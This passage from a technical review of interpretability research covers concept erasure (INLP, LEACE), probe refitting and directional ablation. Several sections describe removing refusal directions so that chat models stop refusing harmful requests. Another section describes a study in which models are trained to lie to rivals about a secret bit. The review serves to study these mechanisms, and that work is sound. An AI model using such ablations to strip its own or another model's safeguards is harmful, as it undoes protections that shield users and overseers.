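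One control deleted the same number of random directions. The other gave the model the property's correct value as an extra input and retrained the prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

Without any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly, because in this version of the test the input included the word to be predicted.

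| Property | Probe accuracy (majority class) | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after INLP | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
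| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but has little effect. A probe identified them far above chance, yet deleting them did not lower BERT's accuracy when the word it had to predict was visible. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, as in BERT's training, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, only about a point more than random deletion did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not predict how much deleting a property lowered BERT's accuracy.

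Elazar and colleagues' evidence that grammatical relations matter is much weaker than the 87-point drop in accuracy suggests. INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions, and deleting 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points. Restoring the grammatical relations brought accuracy back only to 74 percent, so the deletion had destroyed other information as well. The evidence is better for coarse part of speech, where INLP lowered accuracy by 32 points and random deletion lowered it by 4.

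### When every linear probe must fail

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a concept is linearly erased if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A concept is linearly erased when no linear predictor achieves a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same output for every activation. The theorem covers all convex losses, including the cross-entropy loss that logistic-regression probes minimise.

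One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor computes b + Wh from an activation h, so its average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. By Jensen's inequality, a convex loss averaged over the class is at least the loss at that average output, so the predictor does no better on the class than it would if every activation equaled the class mean. If all the classes share one mean m, the predictor can't beat the constant prediction b + Wm.

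Conversely, if two classes have different means μ₁ and μ₀, a logistic-regression probe can beat the best constant prediction. Suppose a fraction p of the inputs belongs to the first class. When the probe's weights w are zero and it makes the best constant prediction, the gradient of its loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). This isn't zero, so a small step in w along μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss.

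The theorem also limits how many directions an eraser has to remove. With K classes, the differences between each class mean and the overall mean add to zero when weighted by class size, so they span at most K − 1 dimensions. Removing that span makes all the class means equal. A two-class concept needs one direction removed (the difference between the two class means), and an 18-class concept needs at most 17.

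Ablating the difference in means linearly erases a two-class concept, but only at the layer and on the data used to compute the means. Ablating the same direction at earlier layers too changes the activations that reach this layer, and their class means may then differ along a new direction. Tigges and colleagues ablated a sentiment direction optimised for its effect on the model's answers, and ablating such a direction isn't guaranteed to linearly erase sentiment at any layer.

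### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many edits make the class means equal. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance, and called it LEACE, for least-squares concept erasure:

h' = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean. The matrix W rescales the activations to have the same variance in every direction (whitening), P projects onto the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that for a two-class concept, LEACE removes at most one direction in the whitened space.

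With two classes, a difference in means δ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

h' = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Both LEACE and ordinary difference-in-means ablation subtract a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, but they calculate the multiple differently. Ordinary ablation uses the component of h along δ. LEACE uses the projection of h onto Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that the linear discriminant, a standard linear classifier, uses to detect the concept.

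Belrose and colleagues illustrate LEACE's advantage over ordinary ablation with activations (x, x + z), where x and the concept z are each 1 or −1, independently of each other. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so ordinary ablation deletes the second coordinate and leaves (x, 0). LEACE computes z as the second coordinate minus the first, then subtracts it from the second coordinate, which leaves (x, x). Both edits erase z completely, but ordinary ablation changes the activations by an average squared distance of 2, while LEACE changes them by 1.

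The difference between erasure methods can be large in real models. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They fitted the erasers in order, recomputing each layer's activations after editing the earlier layers, because each edit changes the input to later layers. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. A method called SAL, which removes the span of the differences in means by orthogonal projection, raised it to 3.24, above the 2.90 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies.

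Both LEACE and SAL satisfy the theorem's condition, so SAL's extra damage can't come from erasing parts of speech more thoroughly. SAL is the many-class version of difference-in-means ablation, and the version tested also set the deleted components to zero instead of their average. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech. However, LEACE's projection can lengthen activations, and in some models this made them grow without limit until Belrose and colleagues blended LEACE with SAL.

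A repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on BERT compared INLP and LEACE one layer at a time. INLP deleted 360 directions, yet a probe could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE reduced the rank by only 17. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11. INLP's damage at layer 6 may therefore have come from deleting so many directions rather than from losing part-of-speech information.

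### Refitting the probe

In most published ablations, researchers delete one direction and don't check what information a new probe can still recover. Jiang ran this check on small networks whose tasks have a known correct label at every position. In the parity task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and tracks whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the permutation task, it reads a sequence of rearrangements of three objects and tracks which of the six possible orders they are in. In the bracket task, it tracks how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10.

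Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network on each task: a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Using four random seeds for each gave 60 runs. In 58 of them, a probe refitted after deleting one direction came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Both exceptions were Mamba networks on the parity task, and only one lost much accuracy. Refitted probes also recovered their accuracy when Jiang deleted all K − 1 directions that the original probe used to separate K classes.

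On the bracket task, deleting the probe's direction reduced the network's accuracy above chance by almost a third, although a refitted probe could predict the label as well as before. On parity and permutations, the same kind of deletion reduced accuracy above chance by between 0 and 4.9 percent. Readers could easily mistake these small losses for evidence that the networks don't use the information the probe detects. An appendix reports larger parity losses, 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer, so the contrast with the bracket task may be smaller than the main figures suggest.

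Jiang then used INLP to delete directions until no probe beat chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. On parity and permutations, the networks lost 0.78 to 0.98 of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 0.039. This is a much stricter control than deleting one random direction, because 100 random directions out of 128 contain on average 78 percent of an activation's squared length.

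These large losses are limited evidence about the network's own computation, for two reasons. First, INLP reached its limit in at least one run for 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, so the erasure was often incomplete. Second, nearly all the parity and permutation deletions took place after the last layer, followed only by any normalisation and the output layer. The output layer has to read the same label that INLP erased, so a network should fail there if the erasure works.

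The bracket task is more informative because the deletions took place earlier in the network. By the end, INLP had deleted so many directions that deleting as many random ones caused losses of 31 to 64 percent, too large for a useful comparison. After 32 directions, however, the transformer had lost 83 percent of its accuracy above chance and the two Mamba versions had lost 56 and 67 percent, while random deletion caused losses of less than 4 percent. The LSTM and GRU results were less clear because those models lost 28 and 14 percent under random deletion.

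Jiang found a similar pattern in two pretrained language models, Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, fine-tuned on the same tasks. Erasing up to 256 of 768 directions removed 89 percent of Mamba's parity performance and 71 percent of Pythia's, while random deletion removed under 3 percent. But INLP reached chance in only 4 of 16 runs on the parity and bracket tasks, and the results varied a lot between seeds.

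The original one-direction test would have been misleading for these models too. For Mamba-130M on parity, deleting the probe direction at the layer where the probe was most accurate lowered performance by 0.02 percent. That direction had no more variance than a random one, so deleting it barely changed the activations. On the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last layer (99.0 percent), where deleting its direction lowered performance by only 0.67 percent. Deleting the probe direction four layers earlier lowered it by 46 percent. Pythia-410M, which Jiang tested only on brackets, also had its most accurate probe and its most damaging deletion at different layers, so probe accuracy doesn't show where a network depends on a direction.

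### Why one direction is enough in theory but failed in practice

The theorem guarantees that deleting one direction can erase parity, but parity was still readable in Jiang's networks after one deletion, and INLP often needed 60 to 100 deletions. Jiang's result is consistent with the theorem because Jiang deleted the probe's weight vector, which isn't necessarily the difference in means.

Suppose the mean activations of the two classes differ by δ, and a researcher removes the component along a unit vector w. The remaining difference is δ − (δ·w)w, which is zero only if w lies along δ. If the cosine between them is 0.71, as in the (y, y) example, the remaining difference is 71 percent as long as the original. By the theorem, a new probe can do better than guessing. If the activations vary little in the remaining directions, it can do as well as the first probe.

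A good probe's direction often differs from δ, as in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy". Jiang also standardised each coordinate before training the probes, so converting a probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. Deleting all K − 1 of a probe's directions also fails because they don't have to span the differences between the class means.

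Belrose and colleagues ran the same kind of refitting test with LEACE on a real model. They used a rank-1 edit to erase the subject's gender from BERT's last-layer activations on short biographies, then trained new logistic-regression probes on the result. The probes scored at chance. R-LACE came close to chance, but INLP did not reach it with a small edit. So removing one direction can pass the test, and the failure Jiang found comes from the choice of direction.

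Jiang used INLP and did not try LEACE, so it is unknown how much accuracy the networks would lose under the smallest sufficient edit. INLP deleted up to 100 directions, but the theorem requires at most 1 for parity, 5 for permutations and 10 for bracket depth. Some of the accuracy loss may come from the extra directions, as seems to have happened in BERT.

The paper's subtitle, *Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*, is therefore right about probe directions but too broad if it includes difference-in-means ablation. With good controls, ablating a probe direction can still show that behaviour depends on that direction, but a researcher needs to refit the probe before concluding anything about whether the information remains.

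### A truth that stayed readable

In a similar example with a more familiar concept, Jayabahu (2026, *The Truth Was Never Gone*) had language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Jayabahu compared models trained by reinforcement learning to do this with models that were only instructed to.

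Jayabahu deleted a truth direction in pairs of models, one trained and one instructed, that played the game equally well. Both models scored 1.000 afterwards. The secret bit was still decodable after the ablation, so Jayabahu treats the result as uninformative about whether the models used the bit.

The study also found that a probe trained only on ally conversations could be detecting either the truth or the answer the model should give. The two are always the same with allies, so a truth probe and an answer probe would have identical training labels, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so a probe's AUROC as a truth detector and its AUROC as an answer detector must add up to 1.

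One version of Gemma-2-9B, trained to lie to rivals, did so every time. The probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.006 at detecting the truth in rival conversations. A probe trained on both ally and rival conversations scored 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that they still contained information about the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

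A refitted probe can also track something other than the concept, which complicates the refitting test. On one version of the prompt, a probe that Jayabahu refitted for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.080 on rival conversations, while a probe trained on another prompt and left unchanged scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both scored perfectly on new ally conversations. A low score after refitting is therefore good evidence of erasure only if the training data separates the concept from whatever usually accompanies it.

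A probe can also read a bit that the model doesn't act on. In the Gemma model, adding the direction from the mixed probe made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful, even when the added vector was longer than a typical activation. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may only have found a stored copy of it. In a harder version, an instructed Gemma model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which makes simple copying unlikely in this version but doesn't show that the model used the result.

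### Information that survives linear erasure

Even perfect linear erasure can leave a concept readable. Suppose that on one coordinate, activations of class A are −1 or 1 and those of class B are −3 or 3, with both values equally common in each class. Both classes have mean 0, so by the theorem the concept is already linearly erased, and LEACE changes nothing. But a nonlinear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by checking whether the absolute value is above 2.

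In this example, a linear rule can still classify with better than chance accuracy. Predicting B whenever the coordinate is above 2 is right 75 percent of the time, because it correctly labels all of class A and half of class B. The theorem doesn't exclude such rules because its "no better than chance" result applies only to convex losses, and accuracy isn't one. A linear probe trained on cross-entropy does perform at chance here, since its best weights are zero.

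*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the same gap affects AUROC. Suppose that, on one coordinate, class A is always at 0 and class B is at 1 three quarters of the time and at −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, but a random member of B has a higher value than a random member of A 75 percent of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A refitting test should therefore report the probe's loss as well as its accuracy or AUROC.

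Information about a concept can also survive in nonlinear form in real data. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear accuracy on gendered words to 49.3 percent, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on the same vectors, and it recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. They expected this because INLP is designed only to stop linear classifiers. The result matters more for an ablation experiment, since the later layers of a network are nonlinear and could use information that a linear probe misses.

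One of Jiang's runs may be an example of this. After INLP deleted 23 directions from one Mamba network on the parity task, a new probe scored 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, yet the network solved the task as well as before. No other small network kept its full performance after complete erasure. The result is surprising because INLP deleted the directions after the last layer, where little of the network is left to recover parity from a hidden form.

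Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard length, could in principle make the classes linearly separable. For example, if one class lies at (±1, 1) and the other at (±3, 1), both have mean (0, 1). Dividing each activation by its length changes the second coordinate to 0.71 for the first class and 0.32 for the second, which a linear output layer can separate. Jiang doesn't test this explanation, and the result comes from a single seed, so it could also reflect a failure of the probe.

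A concept can also remain readable within subsets of the data after it has been linearly erased from the data as a whole. Suppose that among nurses, women's biographies lie at 1 and men's at −1, while among surgeons the positions are reversed. If all four groups are the same size, women and men have the same overall mean, so gender is linearly erased. Among nurses alone, however, gender is still perfectly readable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each class of the task.

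Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on biographies, using a classifier that predicted people's professions from BERT's activations. Before the erasure, the rate at which the classifier correctly recognised people's professions differed by 0.198 between women and men. Erasing gender with LEACE reduced this gap to 0.084 and lowered overall accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. The retrained classifier still treated women and men in the same profession differently, even though linear erasure had made gender unreadable on average.

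Some methods try to erase nonlinear information too. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide how to change each activation. But researchers found that erasers fitted to stop one family of nonlinear functions from recovering the information did not work well against another family.

Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can make a concept unrecoverable by any nonlinear model without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, so that no feasible probe would find it but a network with the key could still use it.

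## What if a concept takes more than one direction?

LEACE shows that linearly erasing a concept with K classes takes the removal of at most K − 1 directions, so one is enough for any two-class concept. But removing one direction may not stop a behaviour, and many concepts have more than two values. Several directions may each produce the same behaviour. Some may compensate when others are removed, so that the behaviour stops only when all of them are removed. The values of a concept, such as the days of the week, may also lie on a curve or a circle.

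Steering alone can't show whether one direction can still produce a behavior after another is removed, so researchers have to test this with ablation. Suppose a request that a model refuses has components (2, 2) along two directions at right angles, and a harmless request has components (0, 0). If the model refuses whenever either component is above 1, adding 2 along either direction makes it refuse the harmless request, and it stops refusing the first request only if both directions are removed. Now suppose the model refuses whenever the two components add up to more than 3. Adding 4 along either direction still makes it refuse the harmless request, but removing either direction from the first request leaves a total of 2, so the model doesn't refuse.

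### Refusal cones

Refusal is the best-studied case. Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 chat models from refusing by removing one direction from each, but this didn't show that no other direction would work. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to look for other directions that produce refusals when added, and that stop refusals when removed without changing answers to harmless requests.

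They found whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from unit vectors b₁, …, b_N at right angles to one another and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no coefficient λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between two perpendicular arrows. The coefficients can't be negative because adding b₁ − b₂, for example, would strengthen refusal along one direction and weaken it along the other.

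Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. The weakest sampled direction had less effect as the cone's dimension grew, and this decline appeared at fewer dimensions in the smaller Qwen models. They suggest that larger models have room for higher-dimensional cones because their residual streams have more dimensions, with 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

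A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one refusal mechanism. The model that adds its two components computes only one number, their total. Removing any direction between the two axes leaves that total between 0 and 2, below the threshold of 3, so the model's refusals have a two-dimensional cone.

### Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

Removing a direction v from an activation doesn't change the component along any orthogonal direction r at that layer, but it can change the component along r at later layers. Suppose the component along v is 4, the component along r is 1, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The r component normally becomes 3, but it stays at 1 if a researcher removes v first.

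Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of interaction in practice. They looked for a refusal direction at exactly right angles to the difference-in-means direction and tracked both through the layers on 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the activation unchanged at every layer. Cosine similarity also depends on the activation's length, so it can change even when the activation's component along the other direction doesn't. For example, removing the first coordinate of the activation (3, 4) leaves the second at 4 but raises the cosine similarity with the second axis from 0.8 to 1. The change is small if the activation has only a small component along the removed direction.

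Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions one after another, requiring each to be independent of all the earlier ones, and still found several that reduced refusals clearly more than random directions did. The later directions had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and removing four or more stopped more than removing the difference in means alone. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar gain.

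Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms. Their results show that several directions contribute, but a single mechanism could produce the same pattern if the model adds up its components along those directions and compares the total with one threshold. Each direction removed would lower the total further, so refusals that had been well above the threshold would also stop. The researchers also acknowledge that they optimised every direction towards the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

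### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete or requires a physical body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and professional advice. Others covered requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities, leave out necessary information or have no determinate answer. The last category was harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses. For each category, the researchers calculated the difference in mean activations between prompts that call for a refusal and harmless prompts.

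Joad and colleagues report a typical cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 between two of these directions in Gemma-2-9B, but only 18 of the 55 pairs in their full table fall in that range, while 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The directions for hate speech and crime have a cosine of 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and wrongly refused requests have a cosine of −0.06. The directions form two broad groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that the model can't fulfil or understand.

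Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of one category had average cosine similarities of at least 0.95. Some of the similarity between categories may come from the method, though. Ten of the 11 directions were computed using the same pool of harmless prompts, so anything unusual about that pool would shift all ten in the same way.

The researchers then removed a single safety direction and counted how many requests in each category the models still refused.

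| Kind of request | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as human | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Has no determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Exceeds the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Is incomplete | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Raises general safety concerns | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Asks for help with a crime | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Asks for hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |

Joad and colleagues put the refusal rate after ablation at roughly 30 to 50 percent in the four non-safety categories. That range fits Gemma, but the other two models refused incomplete requests less often. Llama also refused 43 percent of the general safety requests, about the same rate as in most of the non-safety categories. The researchers selected prompts that Gemma had refused and reused them for the other models, so only the Gemma figures compare a model before and after ablation.

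The safety direction therefore matters for every kind of refusal in Gemma. Removing it also stopped more than half of the non-safety refusals, but the rest must depend on something else.

### Why steering makes refusal look one-dimensional

The results were much simpler when Joad and colleagues added the directions. They steered the models on 200 requests, half of them harmful, of which the models had refused exactly half. At the highest strength, adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of both the harmful and the harmless requests. They describe this as a single control knob.

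The effects were nearly identical only because they had reached the maximum. At a lower strength, the share of harmless requests that Gemma refused ranged from 38 to 82 percent, depending on the direction. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception even at full strength in Qwen, where it had no clear effect on how often the model refused.

None of the 11 directions controlled Gemma's refusals on its own. Removing them one at a time stopped between 0 and 14 percent of its refusals of harmful requests, depending on the direction. Removing the direction from the general safety prompts stopped only 2 percent, so the results in the table above probably came from a different safety direction.

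A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose activations have three coordinates, one for refusal in general, one for safety refusals and one for inability refusals, and the model refuses when they add up to more than 2. A safety refusal has the activation (4, 3, 0) and an inability refusal has (4, 0, 3). Their unit vectors are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.64.

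Adding 3 times either vector to a harmless activation of (0, 0, 0) raises the total to 4.2, so we can't tell them apart by steering. Removing the safety direction from the safety refusal leaves (0, 0, 0), and the model stops refusing. Removing it from the inability refusal leaves (1.44, −1.92, 3), which totals 2.52, so the model still refuses.

A researcher can steer more and more strongly until even a direction that only partly overlaps with the model's refusal signal triggers refusal, but ablation can only remove the activation's existing component along that direction.

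The directions did differ in the wording of the refusals they produced, which a count of refusals alone would not have shown. With the direction for requests that treat Gemma as human, all 25 of its sampled refusals mentioned its nature or inability. With the direction for professional advice, all of them gave safety or ethical reasons.

### A shared core of SAE features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the 11 directions had in common. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a weighted sum of a few learned directions, called features. For each category, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 features in each category, out of 16,384 at each of three layers of Gemma.

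The lists overlap heavily. Any two categories share between 731 and 977 of their top 1,000 features at a given layer. Joad and colleagues report that about 880 features appear in all 11 lists, but this can't be right, because some pairs of lists have fewer than 800 in common. Lists this long may also include many features that hardly distinguish refusals from answers, which would exaggerate how much the categories share.

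Shorter lists of features give more useful evidence. Adding the average direction of a category's top 10 features to Gemma's activations increased refusals much as the original directions did. Random sets of features had much weaker effects.

Other features were specific to a few categories, some to requests for harassment and others to requests to transcribe audio or predict exact future events. GPT-4 wrote these descriptions from the prompts that activated each feature most, and they can depend on the dataset. It described one feature as responding to missing input when given prompts from the combined data, and to requests for malware when given prompts from the crime data.

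Joad and colleagues also use ablation to argue for a shared core, because a direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories generalised better than most of the directions estimated from individual categories. In their summary, they say this mixture stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals, but in their detailed results those figures come from other selections of prompts. The mixture averaged 27 to 46 percent, depending on the model and the number of prompts. This still supports some shared structure, but it doesn't support the claim that a single direction is behind every refusal.

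### Truth and negation

A concept can also take two directions because its representation depends on the form of the sentence. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed this for truth in *Truth is Universal* (2024). In the language models they studied, one direction tracked whether a statement was true. A second also tracked truth, but its sign flipped when the statement contained a negation.

In simplified form, with the two directions at right angles and equal in strength, four statements about Paris would have these components:

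| Statement | Truth direction | Negation-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain. | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain. | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | 1 |

A researcher who uses only the statements without "not" gets a difference in means of (2, 2), halfway between the two directions. Removing it moves both of those statements to (0, 0). The negated statements, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), don't move because they are at right angles to (2, 2). The ablation would therefore seem to have erased truth unless someone also tested it on negated statements.

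With all four statements, the difference in means is (2, 0). Removing this direction linearly erases truth from the data as a whole but, as with gender among the nurses and surgeons, not within each group. The second component still perfectly separates true from false among statements with "not" and among those without it, but with opposite signs. A later layer that can detect the word "not" could therefore recover the truth of every statement unless both directions are removed.

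### Days of the week on a circle

For some concepts, no single direction could represent how their values relate to each other. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) describes a representation as irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is an example, since a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position.

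Suppose a model places the seven days at equal angles on a circle of radius 1. Removing the cosine axis leaves only the sines:

| Day | Cosine (removed) | Sine (left) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A researcher who used the difference in means to find a "Monday direction" would remove the cosine axis, because the average of the other six days is (−0.17, 0). All seven days would still have different values afterwards, so a seven-way linear probe could identify each of them without noise.

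However, the days no longer form a circle. Monday's nearest neighbours are now Thursday and Friday. The distance between Tuesday and Wednesday has fallen from 0.87 to 0.19, so a little noise could make them hard to distinguish. A computation that counts forward by rotating around the circle would no longer work.

The outcome also depends on which axis the researcher removes. Removing the sine axis instead would give Tuesday the same value as Sunday, Wednesday the same as Saturday, and Thursday the same as Friday. To remove the day altogether, the researcher has to remove both axes. Erasing a concept with seven classes can take as many as six directions, but two are enough here because all the class means lie in one plane.

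### Evidence that models use the circle

Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and plotting the part of the activation that each group reconstructed. Days of the week and months each lay in order around a circle in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

They then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 of the weekday questions right, about as many as it would by guessing. A model can therefore represent the days in a circle without being able to use that circle to calculate.

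To test whether the two larger models used their circles, Engels and colleagues moved an activation from one day's position on the circle to another's. They set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, in case the original day was also stored elsewhere. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did. When they moved Mistral's activations to points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

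This is good evidence that the circle is enough to determine which day the model starts from. It isn't evidence that the circle is necessary, because the researchers didn't remove it and leave everything else in place. A model may also have a circular representation that it doesn't use for calculation. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht et al., 2026) concluded that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

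Circles are also hard for SAEs to represent, because each feature has only one direction. If only one feature can be active at a time, and its activation can't be negative, a circle of radius 1 needs 32 evenly spaced features to keep the error below 0.1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It also shows that the usual penalty on total activation favours extra directions even when two would reconstruct the plane exactly. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features that responded to month names, and the 12 with the largest contributions made up only 28 percent of the total activation. Ablating one of these features would therefore remove only a small part of the month representation.

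### A ring or seven separate points

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle might represent time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this and found that the days behave more like seven separate points.

Moving an early activation around the circle in equal steps changed the output of Llama-3.1-8B only a little near each day but quickly between days. Times of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart.

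The steering test is the strongest evidence that the weekday plane doesn't encode continuous time. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a time-of-day direction outside the plane shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on the sign. The plane contained only 0.2 percent of the variation between hours, so removing it should leave most of the information about time of day intact.

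When a sentence left open which of two days it meant, the activation usually stayed near one of them rather than falling in the gap between them, and moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are naturally discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently.

For ablation, it makes little difference whether the concept forms a ring or seven points, because seven points around a circle still span a plane. The distinction matters more when choosing a replacement value. Replacing both components with their averages puts the activation at the centre of the circle, much further in than the undecided sentences moved it, so later layers may not treat it simply as "no particular day".

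### Removing a whole plane of hues

In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) removed an entire circular concept from a small autoencoder. The network compressed a colour into four numbers, scaled them to a vector of length 1, and reconstructed the colour from them. During training, the researchers labelled a small fraction of the vivid colours and pushed those towards the first two dimensions. The hues formed a colour wheel in that plane, with black, grey and white outside it.

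They removed the plane in two ways. In the first, they subtracted both components while the network was running. In the second, they zeroed the weights that write to and read from those dimensions. The network then rescaled the vector of remaining numbers to length 1. In a separate network, where they had fixed red to one dimension, they zeroed only that dimension's weights. The table gives the increase in mean squared error, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1. All the errors were close to zero before the interventions.

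| Colour | One dimension (red) zeroed | Hue plane subtracted | Hue plane zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Lime | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Cyan | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Purple | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zeroing the dimension for red damaged cyan as much as red, because cyan is opposite red on the colour wheel and ablation removes both positive and negative components along a direction. Lime and purple, which are at right angles to both, were unaffected. Fraser and Wielopolski could spare cyan by subtracting only positive components along the red direction, or by training the network to keep other colours out of that dimension.

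Removing the plane damaged every hue in the table and left black, grey and white intact. The network then reconstructed vivid colours as shades of grey. Red, green and blue came out darker than before, and yellow, cyan and magenta came out brighter. Fraser and Wielopolski attribute this difference to the shape of the colour space, in which red, green and blue lie closer to black and the other three lie closer to white.

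The result is this clean partly because the researchers trained the network to put hue in a known plane. In an ordinary language model, they would have had to estimate the plane from its activations, and any part of the circle outside their estimate would have remained after the ablation.

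## Can removing one direction take away an ability?

An ability is a computation a model can carry out, such as adding two numbers, translating a sentence or working out a rule from examples. Most behaviours that researchers have switched off by removing one direction are tendencies rather than abilities. Refusal is a tendency because a model that refuses a request could have answered it. In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the model still produced some clarifying questions after the ablation, so it had not lost the ability to produce them.

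Ablating a direction could lower accuracy by damaging the ability, making the model less likely to use it, or changing the format of its answers. A model can solve a problem correctly and still score zero because it answers in the wrong language or writes a number where the test expects a letter.

### A lost ability or a switch

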